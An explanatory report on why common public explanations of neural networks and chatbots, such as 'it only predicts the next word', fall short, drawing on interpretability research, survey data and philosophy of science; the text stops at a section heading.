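# Common explanations of how deep learning models work: what is wrong with them and why better ones are hard to give

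## What a trained network is, and what the public is told about it

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence behind chatbots, image recognition and machine translation. Its programs, called artificial neural networks, are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by working through examples. Nobody writes down the steps a network takes from a question to an answer. People still want to know what those steps are, and journalists, teachers, companies and officials offer them short accounts, such as that a chatbot "only predicts the next word", that it keeps a blurred copy of the web, or that nobody knows how it works. In this report, a public explanation is an account of this kind offered to non-specialists. Researchers dispute most of the common ones, and following the disputes requires some technical background.

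### Layers, weights and activations

A network takes in numbers and gives out numbers. For a photograph, the input is the brightness of each pixel, and for text it is a list of numbers standing for each word. The network has layers of small units between its input and output. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule to the total, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The result then goes to the next layer. Without the simple rule, all the layers together could be replaced by a single round of multiplying and adding. Language models add an operation called attention, which combines the numbers for one word with those for earlier words through more multiplying and adding, with some rescaling.

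The weights are the network's settings. Training changes them, and they stay fixed while people use the model. The activations are the numbers the units compute as the network processes an input, so they differ from one input to the next. Researchers with access to a model can read every weight and record every activation. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* points out, a neuroscientist would envy that much data, but it doesn't explain how the model works and is little help in predicting how it will respond to a new prompt.

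### How training sets the weights

The weights start out random, and gradient descent improves them step by step. Suppose a network has a single weight, *w*, and its output is *w* times its input. The input is 2, the correct output is 3, and *w* starts at 0.5, so the network outputs 1. The squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4. Calculus gives the slope of this error as *w* changes, which is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. The slope is negative, so the error falls as *w* rises. Training therefore increases *w* by a small fraction of the slope's size, say 0.05 of it, which takes *w* from 0.5 to 0.9. The output is now 1.8, and the squared error has dropped to 1.44. More steps bring *w* close to 1.5, where the error is zero.

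Real training does this for every weight at once, over an enormous number of examples. Nobody tells the network how to get from input to output. That hardly matters with one weight, because only one setting works, but with billions of weights, many settings give a low error, and they may work in different ways. Training ends at one of these settings, and the procedure the weights then carry out is the learned algorithm. In Quanta Magazine, Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compared training a network to growing a tomato, where the gardener waters and weeds but has no idea how the plant works.

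### From text predictor to chatbot

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the right answer is whichever token came next in the original document. The score is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, so a probability of 0.1 gives a score of about 2.3, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7. This score is the training objective, and gradient descent reduces it across a very large body of text.

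To produce a reply, software picks one token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It can always take the most probable token or draw at random among the likely ones. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Lin (2026) emphasizes the difference between the probabilities a model has learned and the text a user sees. Lin argues that bland prose usually reflects developers' choices, such as cautious sampling, and does not follow inevitably from training on the average of the internet.

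After pretraining, developers train the model further on examples of instructions and good answers, on human ratings of its replies, and on tasks such as mathematics or coding where a program can check the result. This stage, called post-training, changes the same weights that pretraining set, rather than adding a layer of politeness over a neutral core. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. In the official app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite replies about subjects like the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The downloaded weights don't include those filters, but part of the censorship remains because post-training built it into the weights. Outside groups have had to retrain the model or edit its weights to remove it.

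The filters are part of the product, and so are many other things that users take for "the AI", including standing instructions that the company places before the user's text, search tools, and stored notes from earlier conversations. When a chatbot recalls a user's job from last month, it is normally because the product saved a note and pasted it into the input, not because the model's weights changed. Changing only the product can also greatly affect how well the whole system performs. Lin reports that adding retrieved documents to the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy on a test of up-to-date factual questions by 32.6 to 49.0% over the same model without them.

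### Three questions inside one "how"

Someone who asks how a chatbot works may want to know what its makers trained it to do, what arithmetic the hardware performs, or what algorithm the model learned, meaning the procedure that gets it from a particular question to a particular answer. Engineers can answer the first two questions in detail because they chose the training objective and wrote the code that does the arithmetic. The learned algorithm is hard to explain, and public explanations often give the objective ("It predicts the next word") or the arithmetic ("It's just matrix multiplication") instead.

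The separation is older than language models. David Marr, who studied vision in the 1970s, proposed that any system that processes information needs explaining at three levels. The computational level describes the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level describes how a physical device carries out those steps. Marr's example was a cash register, which the University of Edinburgh course page *Marr's Levels of Analysis* summarizes. The computational level is the theory of addition, with rules such as that order doesn't affect the total. The algorithmic level is a method, adding the rightmost digits first and carrying when the sum passes 9. The implementation level is the wires and transistors. A different register could add in binary, or by counting, and still follow the same theory of addition.

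A chess program shows why the middle level is useful. The blogger kripken, who works in computer science and neural computation, asks in a post of June 2026 what a person would need to know to beat an old-fashioned chess engine. Knowing that the engine tries to win would not help them play better, and neither would physical access to the computer. It would help to know that the engine looks only three moves ahead, because it would then miss a threat that takes four moves. An engine that relies wholly on memorised positions has a different weakness, because a few odd moves will lead to a position it has not stored. The two engines have the same goal and could run on the same machine. The programmer of an ordinary engine decided how it chooses its moves and could look this up, whereas nobody decided it for a neural network.

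In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply Marr's scheme to today's systems. They put next-token prediction at the computational level and treat it as a starting point, because people define the objective explicitly and can use it to work out what will probably be easy or hard for a model. They stress that the algorithms come out of training, and researchers have to infer them from the model's errors, the judgments it gives, or experiments on its internals.

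Marr's levels do not fit trained networks perfectly. A chatbot is trained on several objectives in succession, so "what it was trained to do" has more than one true answer, and none of them has to be the problem it ends up solving for a user. The lower two levels, algorithm and implementation, are also hard to separate, as Ku and colleagues concede. A cash register's method can be written on paper apart from its wires, whereas a network's method exists only as weights. Ku and colleagues classify research on circuits, the parts of a network that produce a given behaviour, as implementation, while kripken counts the same kind of research as the search for algorithms. I would not read much into this disagreement, because Marr's levels are more useful for sorting questions than findings, and public explanations mix up the questions.

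### What people believe

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank aligned with the Democratic Party according to InfluenceWatch's *Searchlight Institute*, and its partner Tavern Research put some of these questions to 2,301 American adults. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, worked through the public dataset. Most people knew what a chatbot is for: 86% said that it writes and answers questions with text. Asked what it is doing when it answers, they split like this:

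| Answer chosen | Share |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing what words should come next, based on patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| A human in the background writes the answer | 6% |

Using chatbots did not seem to help. Among regular users, 27% chose the guessing answer and 44% the database, almost the same split as in the whole sample. On a separate question about how AI learns to write, 39% said that it read huge amounts of text, while 33% thought that programmers wrote down rules for writing. Frequent users did better on that question. So people may learn where a model comes from without forming a clearer picture of what happens when they press Enter.

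Some of the 45% who picked the answer with "looking up" in it may reasonably have been thinking of web search. Many chatbots can search the web, and when one does, the product interprets the query, pulls up relevant pages and then composes a reply, as Popular Science's *Why you shouldn't trust everything you find in an AI web search* describes. Respondents who had this in mind would be partly right about the product but wrong about the model, and the survey cannot distinguish them from people who think the model stores finished answers. *PatchLens* (2026), a project that adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, avoids this ambiguity in its own quiz by specifying a chatbot that "cannot search the web or use other lookup tools".

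Mishra scores "guessing what words should come next" as the correct answer, so 28% of the public count as right and 72% as wrong. Yet "just next-token predictors" comes first on Lin's list of misconceptions. Lin accepts that the models predict tokens and objects only to treating that as the whole story, and the survey's wording has no "just" in it, so the two don't directly contradict each other. Still, the survey asked what the chatbot is *doing*, which sounds like a question about the algorithm, and the answer scored as correct mostly restates the training objective. Only the phrase "patterns it learned" refers to the procedure, and it would fit nearly any procedure. The database and script answers do describe a procedure, though the wrong one.

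Researchers' own tests also treat text prediction as the correct explanation. *PatchLens* marks "predicting likely text" as the right account of how a model comes to state a falsehood. A comprehension check in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) offers "repeatedly predicting the next most likely word" alongside copying, using search engines and following strict rules, so a sensible participant has no other plausible answer to choose. This is a reasonable way to correct the belief that a model is a database, but a high score on such a test shows that someone has learned the standard public explanation, which is itself disputed.

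### Parrots and minds

Corrections can also err in the opposite direction. SMACNA's *January AI Reality Check* (2026), a notice from a trade association of American sheet-metal and air-conditioning contractors, cites the 45% figure and tries to correct its readers. It says that models don't store what they learn as full sentences "any more than the human mind does", and that they build each new response from scratch, "again like people do". Models can reproduce some passages word for word, which counts against the first claim. The second replaces the comparison to a database with a comparison to a person, and gives no evidence that the two processes are alike.

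Many people already think that AI assistants have intentions. In a September 2025 survey, Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*, 37% said that their main AI assistant probably or definitely has intentions, 47% said that it does not, and the rest were unsure. Only 353 people answered that question, with a margin of error of 6.8 points, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but there is little doubt that a sizeable minority holds this belief.

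Lin argues that the dismissive slogans and the human-like framings make the same mistake of treating one real feature as an account of the whole. Several of the slogans began with a narrower meaning. "Stochastic parrots" was shorthand for a broad critique of large models, covering where their data comes from and what harm their text can do, and "a blurry JPEG" of the web was an analogy with image compression. People dropped those limits as they repeated the slogans, and similar overstatements now appear in official rules. The academic publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science make a broad claim about cognition in their disclosure policies, telling authors that these models are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking".

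Six popular explanations are worth testing separately. Two are mostly dismissive: that a language model only predicts the next word, and that it stores a compressed copy of its training data. A third, that a model can tell us how it reached its answer, treats the model like a person reporting on their own thinking. Two come from research and teaching: that image networks find edges, then parts, then objects, and that concepts inside a network are directions that one can add and subtract. The last, that nobody knows how these systems work, is about equally useful to modest scientists and enthusiastic salespeople.

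The dismissive and the human-like accounts both infer what a network is doing inside, the first from its training objective and the second from its fluent output. Either could be right about a particular model on a particular task. But many different algorithms are compatible with the same objective and the same output, so a faithful explanation, meaning one that matches what the model really computes, needs other evidence.

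## What a good explanation of a trained model must do

An explanation can be faithful to a model, plausible (researchers' word for convincing), or both. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that many papers confuse these qualities and that the confusion is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge will weigh reasons that played no part in the prediction. An unconvincing explanation would probably do less harm, because the judge would be less inclined to rely on it.

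Asking people to rate explanations cannot show which ones are faithful to how the model works. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who could judge that would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random nouns and verbs when the answer is right, and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would find the highlighted punctuation unconvincing, distrust those answers, and make better decisions, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model worked.

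Comparing outputs is a more promising check, but it assumes that two models which make the same predictions must reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this assumption without endorsing it. Marr's cash register is a counterexample, since two registers can give the same totals even if one adds in binary and the other in decimal.

They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation that is simpler than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find an input on which the two differ. It is more useful to know how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. A method might work well enough on film reviews and badly on question answering.

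### What the explanation is for

People also want explanations for different reasons. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) reviewed research that described models as "interpretable" and found no common meaning. Some researchers wanted grounds for trusting a model, or assurance that it would keep working when conditions changed. Others hoped to learn about causes in the world, give a human decision-maker useful information, or check for discrimination. They also disagreed about what made a model interpretable. Some required that a person be able to work through the whole calculation by hand, that each part have a meaning, or that the training procedure come with guarantees. Others accepted an explanation supplied afterwards.

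These standards can rank the same models differently. A person can follow the calculation in a small neural network more easily than in a decision tree (a branching list of yes/no questions) with thousands of branches. By that standard the network is more interpretable, although people often say that decision trees are interpretable and neural networks are not.

Lipton also describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, presumably because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. "Asthma lowers the predicted risk" accurately describes the model, but it would be dangerous as medical advice, because a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care might give asthma patients less of it. An explanation of a model therefore does not necessarily explain the thing the model makes predictions about.

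### Valid explanations and good ones

The most systematic standards for explanations come from mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to recover a network's learned algorithm from its weights and activations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets four conditions that a valid explanation in this field must meet.

A good explanation of a trained model must be about the model, not the product around it. For example, the filters that interrupt DeepSeek's official app explain some of the app's behavior but nothing about the weights. The explanation must also refer to things that really exist in the model. It must give a chain of causes without gaps, so a correlation is not enough. Ice cream sales rise on days with more shark attacks, but hot weather may explain both. It must also be possible to prove the explanation wrong. "The seasons change when Zeus feels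 like it" fails this condition because no weather could count against it.

A valid explanation can still be useless. A printout of every multiplication and addition that a network performs on an input would be about the model, refer to real parts of it, give a complete chain of causes and be easy to check, but nobody would understand the network better after reading it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore list further virtues. Above all, they say, a good explanation should be simple, be hard to vary, and succeed on cases its author had not seen.

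The phrase "hard to vary" comes from the physicist David Deutsch, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt his example. In the Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. Unlike the Zeus story, this one makes a prediction, that winter comes everywhere at the same time, which Australia's seasons show to be false. The myth is also easy to vary, because another goddess with another grievance would give the same prediction. Modern astronomy explains the seasons by the tilt of the Earth's axis. This explanation is hard to vary because it would fail without the tilt, which also explains why the southern hemisphere has its summer during the northern winter.

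They express the idea as a formula for an explanation *E*:

hv(*E*) = log Acc(*E*) − k(*E*)

The accuracy, Acc(*E*), is the probability of the observed data if the explanation is true. Its logarithm is zero when the explanation makes the data certain, and becomes more negative as the data become less likely. The other term, k(*E*), is the explanation's complexity, for instance the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. An explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of this score, meaning that no small edit would raise it. Patching an explanation to fit an awkward observation improves its accuracy but adds complexity, so the patch raises the score only if the gain in accuracy outweighs the added complexity. Swapping Demeter for another goddess changes neither term, so the myth is on a plateau rather than a peak.

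Success on new cases is measured separately, by the same kind of probability as Acc(*E*), but for observations that were not available when the explanation was proposed.

### An invented example

Suppose a network approves or rejects loan applications, and a researcher who wants to explain its decisions has recorded 100 of them. The network and the figures are invented. A bit is the information in one yes/no answer, so logarithms are to base 2.

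The researcher could write down all the answers in a table, which takes 100 bits. The table reproduces the data perfectly, so the logarithm of its accuracy is zero and its score is −100. Someone who knows nothing about the network could instead treat every decision as a coin toss. That account takes almost no bits to state, but it gives the actual sequence of answers a probability of only one in 2¹⁰⁰, so it also scores about −100. The table scores no better than the coin-toss account because each bit of accuracy it gains adds a bit of description.

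Next, suppose the researcher finds a rule based on the applicant's income and the size of the loan. The rule takes 20 bits to state and gets 98 of the 100 answers right. To reproduce the data exactly, the researcher must also list the exceptions. Stating how many there are takes about 6.7 bits, because the number could be any of 101 values, from 0 to 100. Stating which two applications they are takes about 12.3 more, because there are 4,950 possible pairs. The total is about 39 bits.

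The researcher could also say that the rule is right 98% of the time, without listing the exceptions. Stating that rate takes about 6.7 bits. The data are then likely rather than certain, which adds a penalty of 14.1 bits for accuracy. The total score is nearly the same as when the exceptions are listed.

| Explanation | log Acc | k | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| Table of all the answers | 0 | 100 | −100 |
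| Rule plus two listed exceptions | 0 | 39 | −39 |
| Rule, right 98% of the time | −14.1 | 26.7 | −40.8 |

The short rule has two advantages over the table besides neatness. First, it almost certainly captures a real regularity in the network's answers. There are only about a million different 20-bit rules, and if the answers had been coin tosses, the chance that any of these rules would match at least 98 of the 100 answers would be below one in 10²⁰. Second, the rule gives an answer for the 101st application, which is not in the table, and that answer should usually be right if new applications resemble the old ones.

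The exact version of the rule is hard to vary as well. Changing the income threshold would probably create new errors, and dropping an exception would make it contradict the data. Adding "because the network is cautious" would make the rule longer but no more accurate.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define hardness to vary by comparing an explanation with its near neighbours, so the table goes beyond their definition by ranking quite different explanations by score. They also concede that researchers have no settled measure of simplicity. The figure of 20 bits depends on a shorthand that already includes words like "income". Nobody can put an exact number of bits on a newspaper's account of a chatbot, but readers can still ask whether each part of the account helps explain the chatbot's behaviour and whether the account helps with new cases.

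A more serious limitation of the example is that all the evidence for the rule comes from the network's answers. The network might be using the applicant's age, which happened to correlate with income in these 100 applications. The rule would then summarise the network's decisions well but be wrong about how the network makes them.

### Changing the network to see what happens

The companion paper *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's intermediate computations.

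Researchers need interventions to test the intermediate steps, because observation alone can establish only that information is present in the network. In an intervention, the researcher changes an activation or removes a component, then checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Suppose an explanation claims that a certain pattern of activations in the loan network represents income. Following the philosopher Harding, Ayonrinde and Jaburi require three kinds of evidence for such a claim. First, the pattern must carry information about income, so that someone could read income off it. Second, the network must use that information, so that removing it makes the network worse at its task. Third, the pattern must be able to misrepresent income. If the researcher replaces a poor applicant's pattern with a rich applicant's, the network should treat the poor applicant as rich.

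*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows with a small example that removing parts one at a time can give the wrong answer. A network receives a 0 or a 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the network outputs 1 if either unit is 1.

| Intervention | Output for input 0 | Output for input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Hold A at 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hold B at 0 | 0 | 1 |
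| Hold both at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold A at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hold B at 1 | 1 | 1 |

Holding A at 0 changes nothing, so a researcher might conclude that A is irrelevant and that the network works through B. A researcher who started with B would conclude the opposite. The two explanations are equally simple, so preferring the simpler one doesn't help. But holding either unit at 1 changes the output for input 0, which wouldn't happen if the network worked only through the other unit, so both are part of the mechanism.

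Large networks have backups too. Researchers have removed components that seemed important and found that others compensated, which they call the hydra effect. It is easy to see which intervention to try in a network of two units, but in a large one nobody may know. Identifiability is the question of whether the evidence singles out one explanation. It becomes pressing with the rival explanations of small networks discussed later.

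### The dead salmon and the random network

A method can also find an explanation where there is nothing to explain. In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. This happened because a scan divides the brain into a very large number of small volumes, and the analysis tested each one without allowing for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests on pure noise will produce about 50 false alarms.

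*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers replaced all of BERT's weights with random numbers, erasing everything it had learned, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Some patterns in the activations still correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict a property from a network's activations, and it did better than chance.

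A random network still turns different words into different numbers, and a probe can learn which numbers tend to go with good reviews. The probe has then learned something about sentiment even though the network hasn't. Correcting for the number of tests removes the weak correlations, as it does for the salmon, but it doesn't help when an effect is large compared with guessing and no larger than in a random network.

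For that, researchers can use a randomised control. They run the same analysis on many copies of the network with random weights, and count how many copies score at least as well as the trained one. The *p*-value, which is small when luck is a poor explanation of the result, is then

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

With 100 random copies, the smallest possible *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. If four copies match the trained network, *p* is 5/101, just under the usual limit of 0.05.

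The researchers applied this test to three probing tasks. On film reviews, with 1,000 sentences this time, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks, although the later layers were starting to do better. On parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers beat the control.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small language model, Pythia-160m. The researchers kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each word at the input, and randomised the layers after them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and the activations after the random layers accounted for about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, with a clear gap towards the end of the network. So the layers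 did learn something about geography in training, but a comparison with guessing would have greatly exaggerated how much.

This control measures what the trained layers add. A trained network that fails it may still contain the information, because much of what a probe needs to recognise a noun is already present in the embeddings and survives random layers. Researchers still need interventions to test whether a network that passes uses the information. Some heat maps, which are meant to highlight the important parts of a photograph, have failed a similar test.

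### Speculation that hardens into fact

Public explanations often start as remarks in research papers, and the papers are not always clear about which remarks have evidence behind them. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt complain that the field regularly presents speculation as explanation.

One of Lipton and Steinhardt's examples is batch normalisation, a popular technique that rescales activations during training. Ioffe and Szegedy, who introduced it in 2015, wrote that it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", roughly the tendency of the activations' distribution to change during training. According to Lipton and Steinhardt, Ioffe and Szegedy never specified how to measure this change, and later work suggests that the explanation may be wrong. But the technique worked, and the explanation spread with it. Another paper from 2015 already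 called internal covariate shift a "well known" problem.

Lipton and Steinhardt cite their own papers as examples of the problem. Steinhardt had written that having many irrelevant features gives attackers more room to fool a model, but ran no experiment to measure this. They do not want researchers to stop speculating, and they praise the 2014 paper on dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training. That paper compares dropout at length with sexual reproduction, but keeps the comparison in a section headed "Motivation".

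Names can also be speculative. Researchers called one kind of test "reading comprehension". A 2016 study of a popular version found that a single sentence was enough to answer 73% of the questions, and only 2% required several. A journalist who reports that a program has passed a reading comprehension test may repeat the paper accurately and still mislead readers. Lipton and Steinhardt warn that such wording now reaches students, journalists and policy-makers, who are less likely to know what the test involved.

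### When a simplification is harmless

An obvious objection to all these standards is that an explanation for people outside the field has to simplify, and most simplifications are false if taken literally. A standard of strict truth would rule out every public explanation and a good deal of physics.

Philosophers of science call a deliberate distortion of this kind an idealisation. Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik have argued that idealisations can help people understand the world even though they are false. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, applies this work to explanations of AI by comparing a distortion that succeeds with one that fails. The successful one is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. It falsely assumes that the gas particles don't interact, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions hardly affect the result. The law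 therefore gives good answers under those conditions and shows that the interactions don't matter there.

The failed example is a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch public health institute built in 2021. To save computation, the institute assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. As a result, the model attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the institute later removed the assumption.

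Both models contain falsehoods, so falsehood alone cannot explain the failure. Sullivan uses the philosopher Michael Strevens's account of idealisation, which allows a model to distort only things that make no difference to the result. How far road pollution travels makes a large difference to who is responsible for it.

What makes a difference depends on the question. Sullivan also mentions the map of the London Underground, which straightens the lines and tidies up the layout. The map correctly shows where to change trains, but it may mislead someone deciding whether two stations are within walking distance. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, by Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, makes a related point about neural networks as models of the brain. A model has to be accurate only about the features that its users attribute to the real system. No one who uses neural networks this way believes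 that a layer has as many units as the matching brain area has neurons, so the mismatch is no objection.

This suggests a workable standard for public explanations. A falsehood is harmless if it does not change the answers to the questions readers will use the explanation to answer. In the loan example, leaving out the two exceptions would not mislead a typical applicant who wants to know why the network turned them down. But it could badly mislead a regulator who wants to know whether the network treats everyone alike, because the exceptions might be the unequal treatment the regulator is looking for.

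The common belief that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database is a worse explanation. It is harmless if someone only wants to know whether a chatbot can answer questions about history, but people also need to know what happens when the chatbot has no good answer. A database would return nothing, whereas a language model may well give a fluent but false answer.

Philosophers disagree about how widely this defence applies. Will Fleisher uses it to support methods such as LIME, which approximates a network's behaviour around one input with a simple weighted sum and reports which features of the input mattered most. Fleisher argues that these methods, like the ideal gas law, simplify while still identifying what made the difference. Sullivan agrees that they should be judged as idealisations but finds that they often fail by that standard. Anyone who defends an explanation as an idealisation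 still has to check that the parts it distorts don't matter.

Physicists can make that check because they have a more exact equation for gases. They can add as many correction terms to it as they like, and under ordinary conditions those terms contribute almost nothing. They also know that the simple law fails at high pressure, where they use a different one. Nobody has a more exact account of most of what a large network does to compare an explanation with. But anyone who offers an explanation can work out what it predicts for a new input or an intervention, then run the network to see whether the prediction is right.

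The explainer must still guess which questions readers will ask. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that someone who needs guarantees about a safety-critical system wants more precision than someone who only wants to monitor or steer a model. A newspaper has both kinds of reader, and they will use its explanation for purposes the journalist never considered, such as deciding whether to trust a chatbot with a legal question or how to vote on a copyright law. An explanation for the public therefore needs to state its limits.

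## "It only predicts the next word"

In the Searchlight survey, 28% of Americans said that a chatbot answers by guessing what words should come next, which is a fair description of part of what happens. People who say that a model "only" predicts the next word usually also mean that a machine with such a simple job cannot be planning, reasoning or finding anything out. The evidence for that stronger claim is much weaker than the evidence for the description.

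### How a model chooses a word

At each step, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next, and software picks one token. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) uses the example of "Once upon a time", after which "there" gets a very high probability.

The probabilities come from scores. The network's last step gives every token in its vocabulary a number, *s*, and a formula called softmax converts these numbers into probabilities:

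*p*(token) = exp(*s*/*T*) / (sum of exp(*s*/*T*) over all tokens)

The exponentials make every value positive, and dividing by their sum makes the values add up to 1. *T* is the temperature, a setting that developers or users choose. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with the invented scores below:

| Next token | Score | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| there | 5 | 99.7% | 93.6% | 73.6% |
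| in | 2 | 0.2% | 4.7% | 16.4% |
| a | 1 | 0.03% | 1.7% | 10.0% |

At a low temperature the software nearly always picks the favourite, and at a high one the other tokens get more of a chance.

"The next word" sounds like a very short horizon, but the probabilities of single tokens multiply together into the probability of a whole text:

*P*(whole text) = *P*(1st token) × *P*(2nd, given the 1st) × *P*(3rd, given the first two) × …

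A model that got every next-token probability right would also get the probability of every document right. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that if a test can tell a stretch of an imperfect model's text from real text, the model's next-token score can be improved. So a model whose text drifts off topic after twenty words can still do better on its training objective.

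Predicting even a single token sometimes depends on what comes later. Suppose the answer to a riddle is "elephant" nine times in ten and "whale" otherwise, and a reply begins "It is". A model should then give "an" a probability of 0.9, which it can't do reliably without some information about the noun that will follow. This argument is about what good prediction requires, and it doesn't show how any real model does it, or how well.

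### The parrot and the man on the Moon

Two serious arguments stand behind the slogan, and both are narrower than it is.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is mostly about the costs of large models and the harm they can do. The parrot appears in a passage about why people find a model's text coherent. People understand each other partly by guessing what a speaker intends. They do the same with a model's text, so the coherence comes from the reader, since on this account the model has no intentions to convey. It only stitches together linguistic forms from its training data, using the probabilities of their combinations, "without any reference to meaning". Bender and colleagues argue that the model could not use meaning, because its training data contain only the forms.

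This is a claim about meaning, and it does not follow from next-word prediction. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) point out in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that real parrots mimic sounds without predicting anything, while a system that predicts words could in principle be sensitive to what they mean. Whether a model grasps meaning depends largely on one's theory of meaning. But experiments can test two other claims in the passage, that the model stitches linguistic forms together haphazardly and that it produces text without a model of the world.

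*Talking About Large Language Models*, by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2022), makes the best case for remembering that the model's objective is to predict the next word. Shanahan imagines giving a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and getting back "Neil Armstrong". In an important sense, he writes, the question was which words are likely to follow that sequence in human writing. The model's task is the same when it answers "the Shire" to a prompt about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed, even though that is a fact about a novel rather than the world. A user who remembers this will be less inclined to treat fluent text as testimony.

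Shanahan's 2022 paper accepts that models sometimes solve reasoning problems that were not in their training data, and it rejects the idea that they cut and paste. After readers took the paper as a dismissal anyway, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) explained that the word "just" was never meant as a metaphysical claim. Shanahan was concerned with when words like "believes" are appropriate, and thinks they become more appropriate as a system gains cameras, tools or a body.

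The dismissive slogan needs a longer argument, which usually goes unstated:

1. Developers trained the model to predict the next token.
2. So when it answers, it works by estimating which words tend to follow which.
3. A procedure like that cannot plan, reason or produce anything new.

### Training that rewards something else

The first line of this argument fits pretraining, where the right answer is always the token that came next in the document. Much of post-training has no such answer. For example, when a model attempts a mathematics problem and a program checks the result, training raises the probability of whatever tokens led to a correct solution, even if nobody had ever written them.

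The journalist Kelsey Piper shows the difference in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026). Piper installed GPT-2, an old model that has only been pretrained, and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued the sentence with an invented politician who had resigned and then entered Congress in 1887, but did not name a president. When Piper asked for the answer in iambic pentameter, it continued with some family history, as if the request were part of a document. Current chatbots are built to do what the user asks.

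Piper overstates how much post-training contributes by inferring that almost all of the intelligent behaviour comes from it. GPT-2 was a very weak model, as Piper admits, so the comparison mixes the effect of post-training with that of size. Larger models could answer questions after pretraining alone if the prompt looked like a dialogue, and Shanahan describes developers adding a sample conversation, invisible to the user, to make it look like one.

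One of Piper's readers objected that every model remains a next-token predictor at every stage, and that later training only shifts the predictions. Shanahan made a similar argument in 2022. On that view, a model trained on human ratings still predicts likely words, but now the ones raters would approve of, and adding enough approved text to the original training data could produce the same model.

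After training on checked answers, the model still outputs a probability for each token, but a probability of 0.9 no longer estimates how often that token comes next in any existing body of text. It can be called a prediction only of an imaginary corpus made up of whatever the model now tends to write. Anything that produces text, including a person, predicts a corpus in that sense. Piper notes that a chatbot can write surprising sentences on request. A defender of the claim can reply that surprising sentences are the likely continuation of such a request. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call this explanation easy to vary, since it would fit any behaviour equally well.

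Grzankowski and colleagues argue that a product's function can change when its makers rework it for a new use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers started adding colours and moulds for children. WD-40 was designed to displace water, and they argue that this is still its function, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers never reworked the formula for that use. Chatbots are more like Play-Doh, because developers have reworked them to answer questions.

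### From the objective to the procedure

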